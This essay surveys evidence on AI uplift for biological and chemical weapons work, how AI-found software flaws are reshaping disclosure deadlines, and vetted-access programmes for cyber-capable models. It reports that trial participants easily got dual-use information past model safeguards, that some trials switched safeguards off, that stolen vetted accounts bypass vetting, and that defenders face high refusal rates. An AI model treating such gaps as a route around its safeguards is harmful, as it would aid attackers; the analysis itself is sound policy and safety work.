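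The test compares experts with a model working alone, whereas *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested what novices could do with AI. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. Some had up to 13 hours.

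Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores. That comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI. The comparison between the two groups of novices is fairer, although the written part depends on only ten people. The models' safeguards were hardly an obstacle, since nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work.

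AI agents can now do some of the specialist computing themselves. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or beat experts on tasks that combine biology with programming, such as designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for laboratory robots. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes an AI engineer with no background in biology who used a coding agent to reproduce a specialist's computational result in a weekend. However, the engineer had helpful code that the specialist hadn't had.

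Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks in tests like these no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains have come mainly on the harder tasks, which are also thought to matter most for real risks. Low scores used to be a reason to think a model was safe, but high scores are harder to interpret because passing a written test is not enough to make someone a virologist.

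### Why the bench is harder

The fourfold gain on computer-based tasks is much larger than the gain of perhaps 1.4 times in laboratory work. The two figures come from different tasks and different people, so the ratio between them is not meaningful. But mid-2025 models were already outperforming virologists on written tests when Active Site's participants gained little from using them in the lab.

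One of that trial's organisers, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that a trial measures both what a model can do and whether people can get it to do it. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model work out why an experiment was failing. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in on-screen tasks, where models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

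If uplift is limited by how well people use AI, it could grow as they get used to it, even without better models. But four hours of training and eight weeks of practice didn't make Active Site's participants enthusiastic. By the end, people with AI thought it was less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense if they needed to see someone do the work.

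A written question also removes a difficult part of the job, because whoever wrote it has already noticed the problem and decided which facts matter. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* observes that people in a real laboratory have to deal with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A novice may miss a detail that an expert would ask about, and the model can't point it out because it hasn't seen the experiment.

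Even current models are weak at deciding what to do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the moment when the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The agents interpreted earlier results well, but the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the marking criteria. When given one-sentence hints, the agents often showed that they had the knowledge they needed but hadn't applied it. The criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. Choosing a new experiment is also harder than repeating a published one, which is mostly what a person copying earlier work would need to do.

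Professional scientists seem to have had a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Machines could narrow the gap by doing the physical handling. In *ABC-Bench*, researchers ran a script written by OpenAI's o4-mini model on a liquid-dispensing robot, which assembled DNA correctly. This reduces the need for manual skill at one stage of the work. A person without a well-equipped laboratory would still have to obtain the robot, and assembling DNA does not by itself produce a virus.

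### People who already have some training

Complete beginners are the easiest to study because they all start from roughly the same place, but they may not be the people AI helps most. Chan and colleagues expect someone with basic university training in biology to gain more than a novice, because that person can ask precise questions and judge the answers. An expert in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill a particular gap, while an expert in the field itself would mainly work faster.

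This matters for estimates such as Michael Montague's, which assumed that nine in ten trained people didn't know how to do the hardest step. Those people already have laboratory skills, and AI could plausibly supply the knowledge they are missing, whereas a novice lacks nearly everything. Endo, Aum's virologist, was in a similar position to these trained people when he tried to work with bacteria.

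Most of the evidence on trained people comes from exercises in which they write plans. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview by having biologists with doctoral-level training plan a difficult virology procedure. Those using the new model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*. Nobody produced a complete plan. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since people using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using Opus 4.6.

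In another exercise, participants planned a catastrophic biological attack. Expert graders found no plan that was both much better because of AI and likely to succeed. *CB Threat Models*, from the same online summary, lists the weaknesses Anthropic saw in the model: it tended to choose complicated approaches over practical ones, and it couldn't reliably tell which ideas would work. A knowledgeable user could correct some of these weaknesses, which is another reason to expect trained people to get more out of the model.

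According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. Its assessments now focus on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. The review recommends that Anthropic run more tests with people. That seems right, because a company can sensibly assume the worst when it designs safeguards, but that assumption doesn't show how much the models actually help.

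Scientists have also tested AI with skilled people carrying out the lab work. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 tried to make a simple DNA cloning procedure more efficient. It proposed changes over several rounds of real experiments and came up with a new approach. The project had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't measure how much the AI helped. It does suggest that results from novices are a poor guide to what happens when skilled people do the lab work.

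### Chemistry

Much less evidence about chemistry is public. In the best-known demonstration, from 2022, researchers changed a drug-design model to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it. Chan and colleagues recount that within hours it had generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including some known agents. The demonstration alarmed people because it was so easy. But it came before today's chatbots, and it tested how quickly a computer could list molecules, not whether anyone could make them.

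Chan and colleagues also describe ChemCrow and Coscientist, two systems built on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and ran them on automated equipment. Software can evidently take over some of a chemist's work where somebody has already bought and set up the machines. That doesn't show how much the same software would help an untrained person with ordinary glassware.

Signature Science (2026), an American contractor, says it designs tests of how much AI helps people with laboratory chemistry, but its announcement gives no results. Active Site says its own method could cover chemical synthesis. A public trial would be especially useful because the findings from biology may not apply to chemistry. If written instructions help people more in chemistry than in biology, as Richard Danzig concluded from Aum Shinrikyo's experience, then improving those instructions might also help a novice more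 in chemistry.

Anders Breivik's bomb suggests that AI's uplift in chemistry could be small, because a determined amateur may already get quite far without it. That would not be reassuring, since it would mean that the difficulty of getting materials, more than a lack of skill, was already the main barrier to an attack.

### Security

Security research involves no laboratory work, so testing a model alone comes much closer to showing what its user could do. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the decision, argued that a public release would have given attackers previously unknown exploits for "essentially all the software on Earth".

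Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Even without that jump, models would have reached that level by about November 2026 if the trend had continued. It was less clear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice.

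A model that can write exploits undermines Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws, even if it never finds a flaw itself. A model that finds new flaws also threatens the disclosure embargo. Mythos Preview clearly made exploits easier to write, and may have made flaws easier to find.

Anthropic reports that the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 across its internal security tests. Their successors appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards against misuse in security and biology. The safeguards are therefore the main barrier between an ordinary customer and expert hacking ability. The customer's lack of training matters much less than it did, because an agent can carry out a long task that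 its user doesn't understand.

A test of a model alone doesn't show whether a beginner would choose a worthwhile target, notice when the agent had gone wrong or avoid getting caught. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested people using 2026 models, though on AI engineering rather than hacking. Participants had eight hours to make a program that trains AI models run faster. Some used Fable 5 and the rest used the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot, but it shows that a newer model can make a large difference even to people who already have a capable one, which is a reason to distrust trials that are more than a year old.

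### What has fallen and what nobody has measured

Biologists have largely lost their advantage over novices in work done on a computer. With AI, a novice can answer specialised questions better than many experts working without it, and an AI agent can do computing that once needed a specialist. In security, writing exploits now takes less skill for anyone with access to a leading model that doesn't refuse the task.

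Laboratory work is becoming easier to plan. Half of Active Site's AI users who requested materials had an unworkable plan for assembling DNA, and newer models would have corrected some of those plans. It is uncertain whether the users with corrected plans would then have finished, and how much the later stages benefit from better advice. The need for manual skill has changed least, except in simple work such as growing cells and in tasks that a robot can do.

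Public studies have not measured several important things, including how much AI helps trained people at the bench, how much it helps untrained people with chemistry, and whether it helps with the later stages that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers hardest, such as production in quantity. Differences in how studies handled safeguards add another uncertainty. Active Site switched them off, Zhang and colleagues mostly left them on, and *ABC-Bench* excluded refusals. A trial without safeguards shows what a model could do for someone who got past them, while one with safeguards shows what an ordinary user would get. The participants were also paid students, volunteers and staff. A person intent on harm might persist longer, but would have to work in secret and without a well-stocked laboratory.

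The most useful next trial would repeat Active Site's, again with a harmless virus, but with late-2026 models and two kinds of participant: complete novices, and people with a biology degree who have never worked in virology. Half of each kind would have AI. If a share p₁ of people succeed without AI and p₂ succeed with it, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

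for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If 6% of novices succeed unaided and AI doubles that to 12%, each group needs about 350 people, more than four times as many as Active Site had. If 30% of the graduates succeed unaided and AI doubles that to 60%, 40 people in each group would be enough. Trained people are therefore cheaper to study as well as more worrying, provided the organisers can find enough of them with similar experience.

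Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial. METR's author wants such trials about twice a year and thinks money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run them.

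## How AI changed vulnerability disclosure in 2026

Keeping a software flaw secret for 90 days is safe only if nobody else is likely to find it in that time. That used to be a fair assumption, because finding new flaws took rare skill. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced that this assumption no longer held and that they would publish flaws sooner.

### How often two people found the same flaw

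In 2017, when most people still searched for software flaws without much help from AI, two research teams tried to measure rediscovery, or how often different people find the same flaw. Both were interested in whether governments should report the flaws they find or keep them for spying. Keeping a flaw secret does less harm if other people seldom find it.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), the RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart obtained a private exploit-development group's records of more than 200 exploits over 14 years. The exploits targeted flaws that had no public fix. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of these flaws other people had since found and made public. The median share was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.76% over a year and 40% over the full 14 years.

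*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports instead. It covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all serious, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. A flaw counted as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. After three months, the rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, 11 and 23 times RAND's figure.

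Much of the gap comes from whose flaws each team counted. The private group wanted flaws useful for breaking into computers. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who hunt for flaws to report them look for different ones and use different methods, since automated testing often finds different flaws than an expert does by reading the code. In the other study, everybody examined the same few popular programs, and many hoped for a reward. Herr and colleagues also note that RAND had reliable dates for only about 127 flaws, or nine a year.

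An embargo depends on the chance that an attacker finds a flaw a defender has already reported, and neither study measured exactly that. A vendor's list of duplicates omits attackers who keep a flaw to themselves. It also omits most people who find the flaw after the patch is out, because they have little reason to report it. Even people who find a flaw before the patch can be missing from the records. Two groups found Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one. Herr and colleagues think their figures are probably too low.

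They also counted a flaw as rediscovered if it was found by both an outsider and ClusterFuzz, Google's automated system for testing Chrome, even if the outsider had used similar software. They reasoned that once a tool is widely available, attackers are more likely to be using it too. A public AI model is such a tool, and it takes much less skill to use.

### What ten times as many finders would do

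The formula for the chance of at least one defection also works for rediscovery. If finders rediscover a share q of flaws in some period, k times as many finders working independently would rediscover a share of 1 − (1 − q)^k. Nobody knows how much AI has increased the number of effective finders, so the table assumes a tenfold increase for illustration.

| Flaws | Found again within 1 month | Within 3 months | 1 month, ten times the finders | 3 months, ten times the finders |
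|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 6.9% | 9.5% | 51% | 63% |
| Android | 13.9% | 20.2% | 78% | 90% |
| RAND's private group | Not reported | 0.87% | – | 8% |

Someone else would usually find a flaw during a three-month embargo if the Chrome figures apply, but usually would not if RAND's do.

Cutting the embargo from three months to one helps less than one might expect. In the Chrome row, it lowers the chance of rediscovery only from 63% to 51%. Assuming a constant rate makes the shorter embargo look much better. The first version of *Taking Stock* (Herr and colleagues, July 2017) gave a rediscovery rate for Chrome of 12.57% within 60 days in its abstract. At a constant rate, that becomes about 18% in 90 days. With ten times the finders, it would be 87% in 90 days but only 49% in 30.

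That starting figure was wrong, though. Herr and colleagues revised the Chrome data in October 2017, after realising that many apparent duplicates came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting a flaw twice. They also found that the rate changes over time, with more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android coming in the first month. Some of this early concentration may only reflect the fact that duplicate reports tend to stop once a patch appears.

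The tenfold figures may also be too high because some flaws are much easier to find than others. If all of the Chrome flaws had been equally easy to find, only about 6% of those with a second report would have had a third, but about 20% did. Extra finders mostly rediscover the easy flaws and add less to the chance that somebody finds a hard one. However, AI may also be making hard flaws easy to find, and a calculation based on 2017 data can't account for that.

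A second finder may report the flaw rather than exploit it. Suppose ten times as many people are looking, but only one in ten would exploit what they find. The chance that an attacker finds a given Chrome flaw within three months is then back to 9.5%. An embargo would still protect most flaws, while publishing one before it is fixed would reveal it to every attacker at once. So the case for abandoning secrecy depends heavily on how many of the new finders are hostile, which is much harder to measure than the number of duplicate reports.

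### The argument among maintainers

The people who handle vulnerability reports were arguing about this months before the large companies changed their rules. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote to the public mailing list oss-security about a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models (Stanley 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). He was "sorely tempted" to assume that other people could easily find any flaw a model had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

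Stanley also worried about leaks through the models. Maintainers were asking chatbots to help write fixes and advisories for flaws still under embargo. If the companies running the chatbots trained new models on those conversations, other users might learn about the flaws.

Jacob Bachmeyer thought the first worry was more serious. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that anyone who asks a model a similar question should expect a similar answer, so "LLM-discovered vulnerabilities should be considered already publicly known". He would allow maintainers to use a model on their own computers during an embargo. But he thought using an online service should count as breaking the embargo, because attackers would have a strong incentive to break into a service that held so many secret flaws.

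The next day Stanley explained that private handling was already failing for more ordinary reasons. His projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but they had so many reports to manage that people were breaking embargoes by accident. Many developers relied on AI tools and resisted giving them up for secret work. If the projects made reports public immediately, the whole community could help with the fixes instead of leaving them to a few exhausted coordinators.

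Colleagues had given Stanley three arguments for keeping embargoes:

- Some business licences promise that the AI company won't let a model learn from a customer's conversations.
- New information takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than any embargo his projects allow.
- Models are slow and expensive, so finding the same flaw again isn't trivial.

The first two arguments answer the worry about leaks reasonably well, but they don't answer Bachmeyer, because a second person can find the same flaw without seeing any of the first person's work. The argument about cost does answer him, and it was fairly persuasive in April. Stanley took a middle position and would remind colleagues to keep flaws secret only when necessary and to be careful with shared AI services.

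Other maintainers seemed to go further. On 20 May, Coopersmith (2026), who works on Oracle's Solaris operating system, linked to statements by the developers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used programs for looking up internet addresses. He wrote that they faced similar floods of reports and seemed to agree with Stanley's first instinct.

### Flaws at $1,280 each

The argument about cost is weaker than it was. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that found, confirmed and drafted patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each flaw could let an ordinary user take complete control of a computer. Kovacs (2026) reported in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that the AI cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 a flaw.

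AI agents found 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, including 948 that gave full control, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Hacking contests pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for one comparable exploit. The agents first picked out the 7% of the kernel's code that looked most promising, then proposed possible flaws and weeded out false ones by trying to exploit them on isolated virtual machines.

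These flaws are less dangerous than the total suggests, because an attacker needs some access to a computer before using one. Most of the exploits also failed against a hardened version of Linux that Google uses for a contest. But OpenNET reports that 21 worked there, while everyone else, including human contestants, had demonstrated only 26 in that contest during 2026. The high prices once paid for undisclosed flaws were a sign that few people could find them. At $1,280, a criminal gang could afford to look for its own, if it had a model as good as OpenAI's without safeguards to block the search.

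The run also gave a hint of how much different finders' discoveries now overlap. People were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. The overlap was complete in a smaller case involving PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported the same flaw and a second one that was part of the same response, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

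The two cases make it hard to maintain that rediscovery is still rare, but neither gives a rediscovery rate comparable with those from 2017. The kernel figure doesn't show who found each flaw first, and PHP is a single example that became famous partly because it was so serious.

Now that AI makes flaws easier to find, maintainers are also overwhelmed with reports. The security company Trail of Bits worked with OpenAI to look for flaws in open-source software. In the first week, they found hundreds of bugs and sent 64 proposed code changes to maintainers across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The company acknowledges that overstretched maintainers have to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms. OpenAI says human engineers in its programme check the findings before maintainers see them. Many other people who use chatbots to look for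 bugs presumably skip that step.

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, similarly points out that after a flaw is found, someone still has to decide whether it is a real threat and then fix it. TechSpot reports that AI tools caught most of the bugs in recent kernel releases, but that the vast majority of the kernel's recorded flaws are minor or affect obsolete features. Earlier in 2026, kernel maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers and the code for ISDN, an old type of telephone connection. Deleting code that hardly anyone uses is one of the few ways to reduce a backlog of flaws without writing more patches.

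### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero announced its new policy on 13 November. It no longer allows extra time around a patch, and will publish a flaw a set number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in late 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
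| New deadline | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others |
| Wait after a patch before publishing details | None | 30 days, down from 45 |
| Flaws already under attack | Google's separate policy | 7 days |
| Possible exceptions | Rare cases, such as some hardware flaws | Software that is hard to update; flaws in a technical standard |

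Both give rediscovery as a reason. Anthropic's old policy, like many others, assumed that bugs were fixed at human speed and that two people were unlikely to find the same one. "Neither assumption holds today," the company writes. It sees more rediscovery as models improve, though it doesn't say how much. Silvanovich also reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Negotiating with a vendor over each one, including whether a fix works, was becoming unmanageable, whereas software can apply a fixed date because it needs no negotiation.

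The two policies differ on how much a patch reveals to attackers. A patch shows which code changed, which can help an attacker work out the flaw. In RAND's data, turning a known flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days, which gave users some time to install an update. Silvanovich thinks AI has cut the time from patch to attack so far that zero is a "reasonable, though imperfect" estimate. If so, Anthropic's 30-day wait mainly protects users from attackers who don't use AI to analyze patches. It could also harm users by making them think they have time to spare.

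They also disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Anthropic gives vendors an extra two weeks for less serious flaws, which lets an overworked maintainer fix the worst ones first. Silvanovich objects that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do, not how likely an attacker is to find it. That is true, but a maintainer who can fix only one of two flaws this week should still fix the more dangerous one. In 2017 the bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% of those one level down. A deadline based only on the chance of rediscovery might therefore put less severe flaws first.

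While Project Zero was drafting its policy, vendors objected that publishing flaws much sooner could help attackers while companies were still learning to make repairs faster. They also objected that vendors might fix flaws reported by Project Zero before worse ones reported by people who set no deadline, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in stages over more than a year. This addresses the first and third objections reasonably well, but any deadline that only some finders impose could still lead vendors to fix less serious flaws first.

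Anthropic recognises that its shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch or workaround with each report where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large number of findings. The new deadlines don't cover flaws that its AI has found but no person has reviewed. This exception is sensible, since maintainers shouldn't have to face a deadline for a report that may be wrong.

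In the announcement, Anthropic also admits that it hadn't published some of its reports of serious flaws, even though they had already passed the old 90-day deadline. It is giving the maintainers of that software another 30 days. The delay was probably kind to the software's users, but Schneier's explanation of why deadlines work depends on vendors believing that the finder will publish, and a maintainer who has seen one deadline pass without consequence has less reason to believe that about the next.

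### A slower plan for the worst flaws

OpenAI went in almost the opposite direction. In October it proposed a five-stage process for critical flaws that affect many products at once, and asked maintainers and researchers how long the secrecy should last. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also have AI models look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
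2. Organisations that protect many users get early notice, so that a hosting company, for example, can prepare a temporary defence.
3. Governments join in. For PHP they included the White House's Super Intelligence Force and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

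Maintainers have the final say over who learns about the flaw early. They are supposed to consider how many people an organisation protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret. The group would reconsider its timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, or a public patch revealed it.

The PHP response took two months, so a 30-day deadline would have expired about halfway through, which is a good argument for Anthropic's exceptions. The process still depends on trusting people to keep the flaw secret. More people learn of it at each stage, at least one other team had already found it, and CERT/CC warns that large embargoes tend to leak. Zorz notes that the time to prepare may also run short if attackers' tools are close behind the models that find the flaws. Preparing thousands of websites in advance is probably worth the added risk of a leak when the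 flaw is in software behind a large part of the web, but nobody could run a process like this for each of 948 kernel flaws.

OpenAI also asks a more radical question, whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a flaw to get back into systems they own but can no longer control, so they can patch them. It imagines software that continuously scans the whole internet and either warns the owners of vulnerable sites or repairs the sites itself. This would help the many organisations that never install updates, but someone would have to decide who may enter other people's computers for their own good, and hacking laws currently forbid such entry in most circumstances.

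### How early attackers strike

Shorter deadlines make the most sense if attackers move quickly. Analysts often measure attackers' speed by the average time between a patch and the first known attack. This average can be negative because some attackers use a flaw before a patch exists. For example, if attacks on two flaws begin 5 and 10 days after their patches, and an attack on a third begins 45 days before its patch, the average is −10 days, even though two of the three attacks came after the patch.

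A few flaws that attackers have exploited secretly for years can pull the average down a long way, so a negative average doesn't mean that attackers usually strike first. Bilge and Dumitras documented such attacks in 2012, well before capable AI. Writing exploits quickly isn't new either. Almost a third of those in RAND's records took a week or less.

Healey's figures still suggest that the gap between disclosure and the first confirmed attack has shrunk sharply in five years. AI could explain much of the recent decline, but the timing alone can't show how much, because criminals have also become better organised and defenders better at noticing attacks. The right policy depends on how attackers are using AI to find flaws. If they are learning about flaws from patches, users need to install updates faster, but if they are finding flaws first, faster updates don't help until a defender has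 found the flaw too.

### Stricter rules, fewer secrets

The organisations that find the most flaws, including Project Zero, Anthropic and OpenAI, still follow the disclosure norm of reporting flaws privately and allowing time for a fix. The norm is getting stricter for the companies that receive the reports. By 2028, Project Zero will give them a third of the time to respond that it gives them now.

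The embargo norm is closer to breaking down among open-source maintainers, some of whom now doubt that an AI-found flaw is worth keeping secret at all. They have thought about this carefully and argued it out in public, much as the supporters of full disclosure did in the 1990s. But if a project publishes every AI-found report on arrival, its users lose the protection that an embargo was supposed to give them, and the calculation with one hostile finder in ten suggests that this protection may still be worth having.

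The old norm worked partly because the few people who could find a flaw agreed to keep quiet about it for months. The new 30-day deadlines are meant to get a flaw fixed before strangers find it, on the assumption that they will find it whatever the profession thinks of them. This rule is better when thousands of people outside any profession can find flaws, but it depends much more on people who can repair them, and they are still scarce.

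None of the shorter deadlines has taken effect yet. Vendors built their good record of meeting Project Zero's deadline when they had 90 days and far fewer reports, so that record is a poor guide to what will happen at 60 days, let alone 30. If vendors start missing the deadline in large numbers, Project Zero will have to choose between publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws and backing down.

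## Whether expert-level AI can be reserved for vetted users

Leading AI models can now write exploits for people with no security training, so AI companies have started deciding who may use that ability. Under verified access, a developer gives its strongest capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. These checks partly replace the barrier that long training used to create. They can work only while nobody offers a similar model without them.

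### How developers vet people

Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI took a broader approach the same month, planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It would focus less on restricting what its models could do and more on checking who used them, Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

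Anthropic now takes applications too, through its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026. Applicants prove who they are, describe their security work and vouch for the security of their own systems. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. It normally keeps records of what approved users do, has people review activity that its software flags, and may narrow or withdraw access. A company with access can use the model on its own code, but it needs separate approval to do security work for customers. Those customers may receive a finished report but may not use the model themselves.

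OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a similar programme.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red |
| Open to individuals | Lowest level only | Both levels |
| Purpose | Description of the applicant's security work | Legal statements that the work is authorised |
| Account security | Phishing-resistant login, required at the lowest level by 15 December 2026 | Hardware security keys for individuals since September 2026 |
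| After approval | Stored records and human review, with some exemptions | Monitoring and limits on approved uses |

The login rules matter because someone who steals a vetted user's account gets past all the vetting.

OpenAI also measured how often its models responded to advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of these requests from ordinary users and 2.0% from users approved for Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red approval, responded to 95.0%. Blue approval therefore helps mainly with routine defence, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and OpenAI reserves nearly all of the riskiest help for Red.

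A developer can check a user's identity much more easily than their purpose. The same attack on a company's website is a legitimate test if the company has agreed to it and a crime if it hasn't, and the request may look identical in both cases. OpenAI acknowledges in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that wider access depends on greater confidence about which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised.

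Like the well-run commons Ostrom studied, these programmes have a clear boundary, a monitor and penalties that can start small. But the monitor is a company rather than a colleague, and it sees only what users type and what the model does. Vetting also admits trusted people who later turn out to be dangerous. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would probably have passed any check on his identity, employer and field of work.

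### What Glasswing's head start produced

Partners with large security teams used their early access to find many flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as its earlier tools had caught, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its core systems, according to SecurityPal (2026). By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical.

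Open-source projects fared much worse. Coopersmith (2026) told other maintainers in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that, by the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 of them and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws.

The situation had improved only slightly after nearly five months. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the vulnerability data vendor VulnCheck, examined the ledger in which Anthropic records its findings. Anthropic reported 26,153 findings, but fewer than one in ten had reached a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed 202, Anthropic had withdrawn 245, and another 2,096 were with maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. At about 40 fixes a month, those would take more than four years. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, a faster rate that would shorten the wait to about two years,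 but Garrity couldn't reconcile that number with the ledger.

Claude also overrated the severity of the flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If the partners' findings were overrated to the same extent, fewer than 6,000 of the 10,000 flaws counted as serious would be. The partners may have judged their own software more carefully, though.

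In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without the details. Some secrecy about unfixed flaws is unavoidable, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic's totals are inconsistent.

Anthropic says that checking findings by hand is the slowest step. Defenders get no head start from a finding that waits in a queue for months. Maintainers fixed 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them.

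### Who gets refused

Safeguards strict enough to stop criminals also stop many people doing legitimate work, as Hugging Face's investigators and Andrew Ng's team discovered. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders faced high refusal rates from all the leading models. Approved users could still be refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for vetted specialists, responded to only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test, and security researchers complained about it.

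Verified access also lets private companies decide who counts as a security professional. Anthropic considers whether an organisation's main business is defensive security, which legal environment it works in, and whether anyone could force it to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. Independent researchers can't get the two higher levels of access, even though they created much of the modern disclosure norm.

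These criteria are reasonable for a company that could be blamed for an attack. But peers have a say in who joins the Linux distributors' private lists, while an applicant to Anthropic depends on the judgement of a supplier with commercial and political interests. For the top level, Anthropic reviews new applicants together with the US government, so a foreign bank or hospital may need the approval of both.

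Governments can also block access for everyone. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, recounts in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026) that a US export restriction effectively banned Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Within days, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

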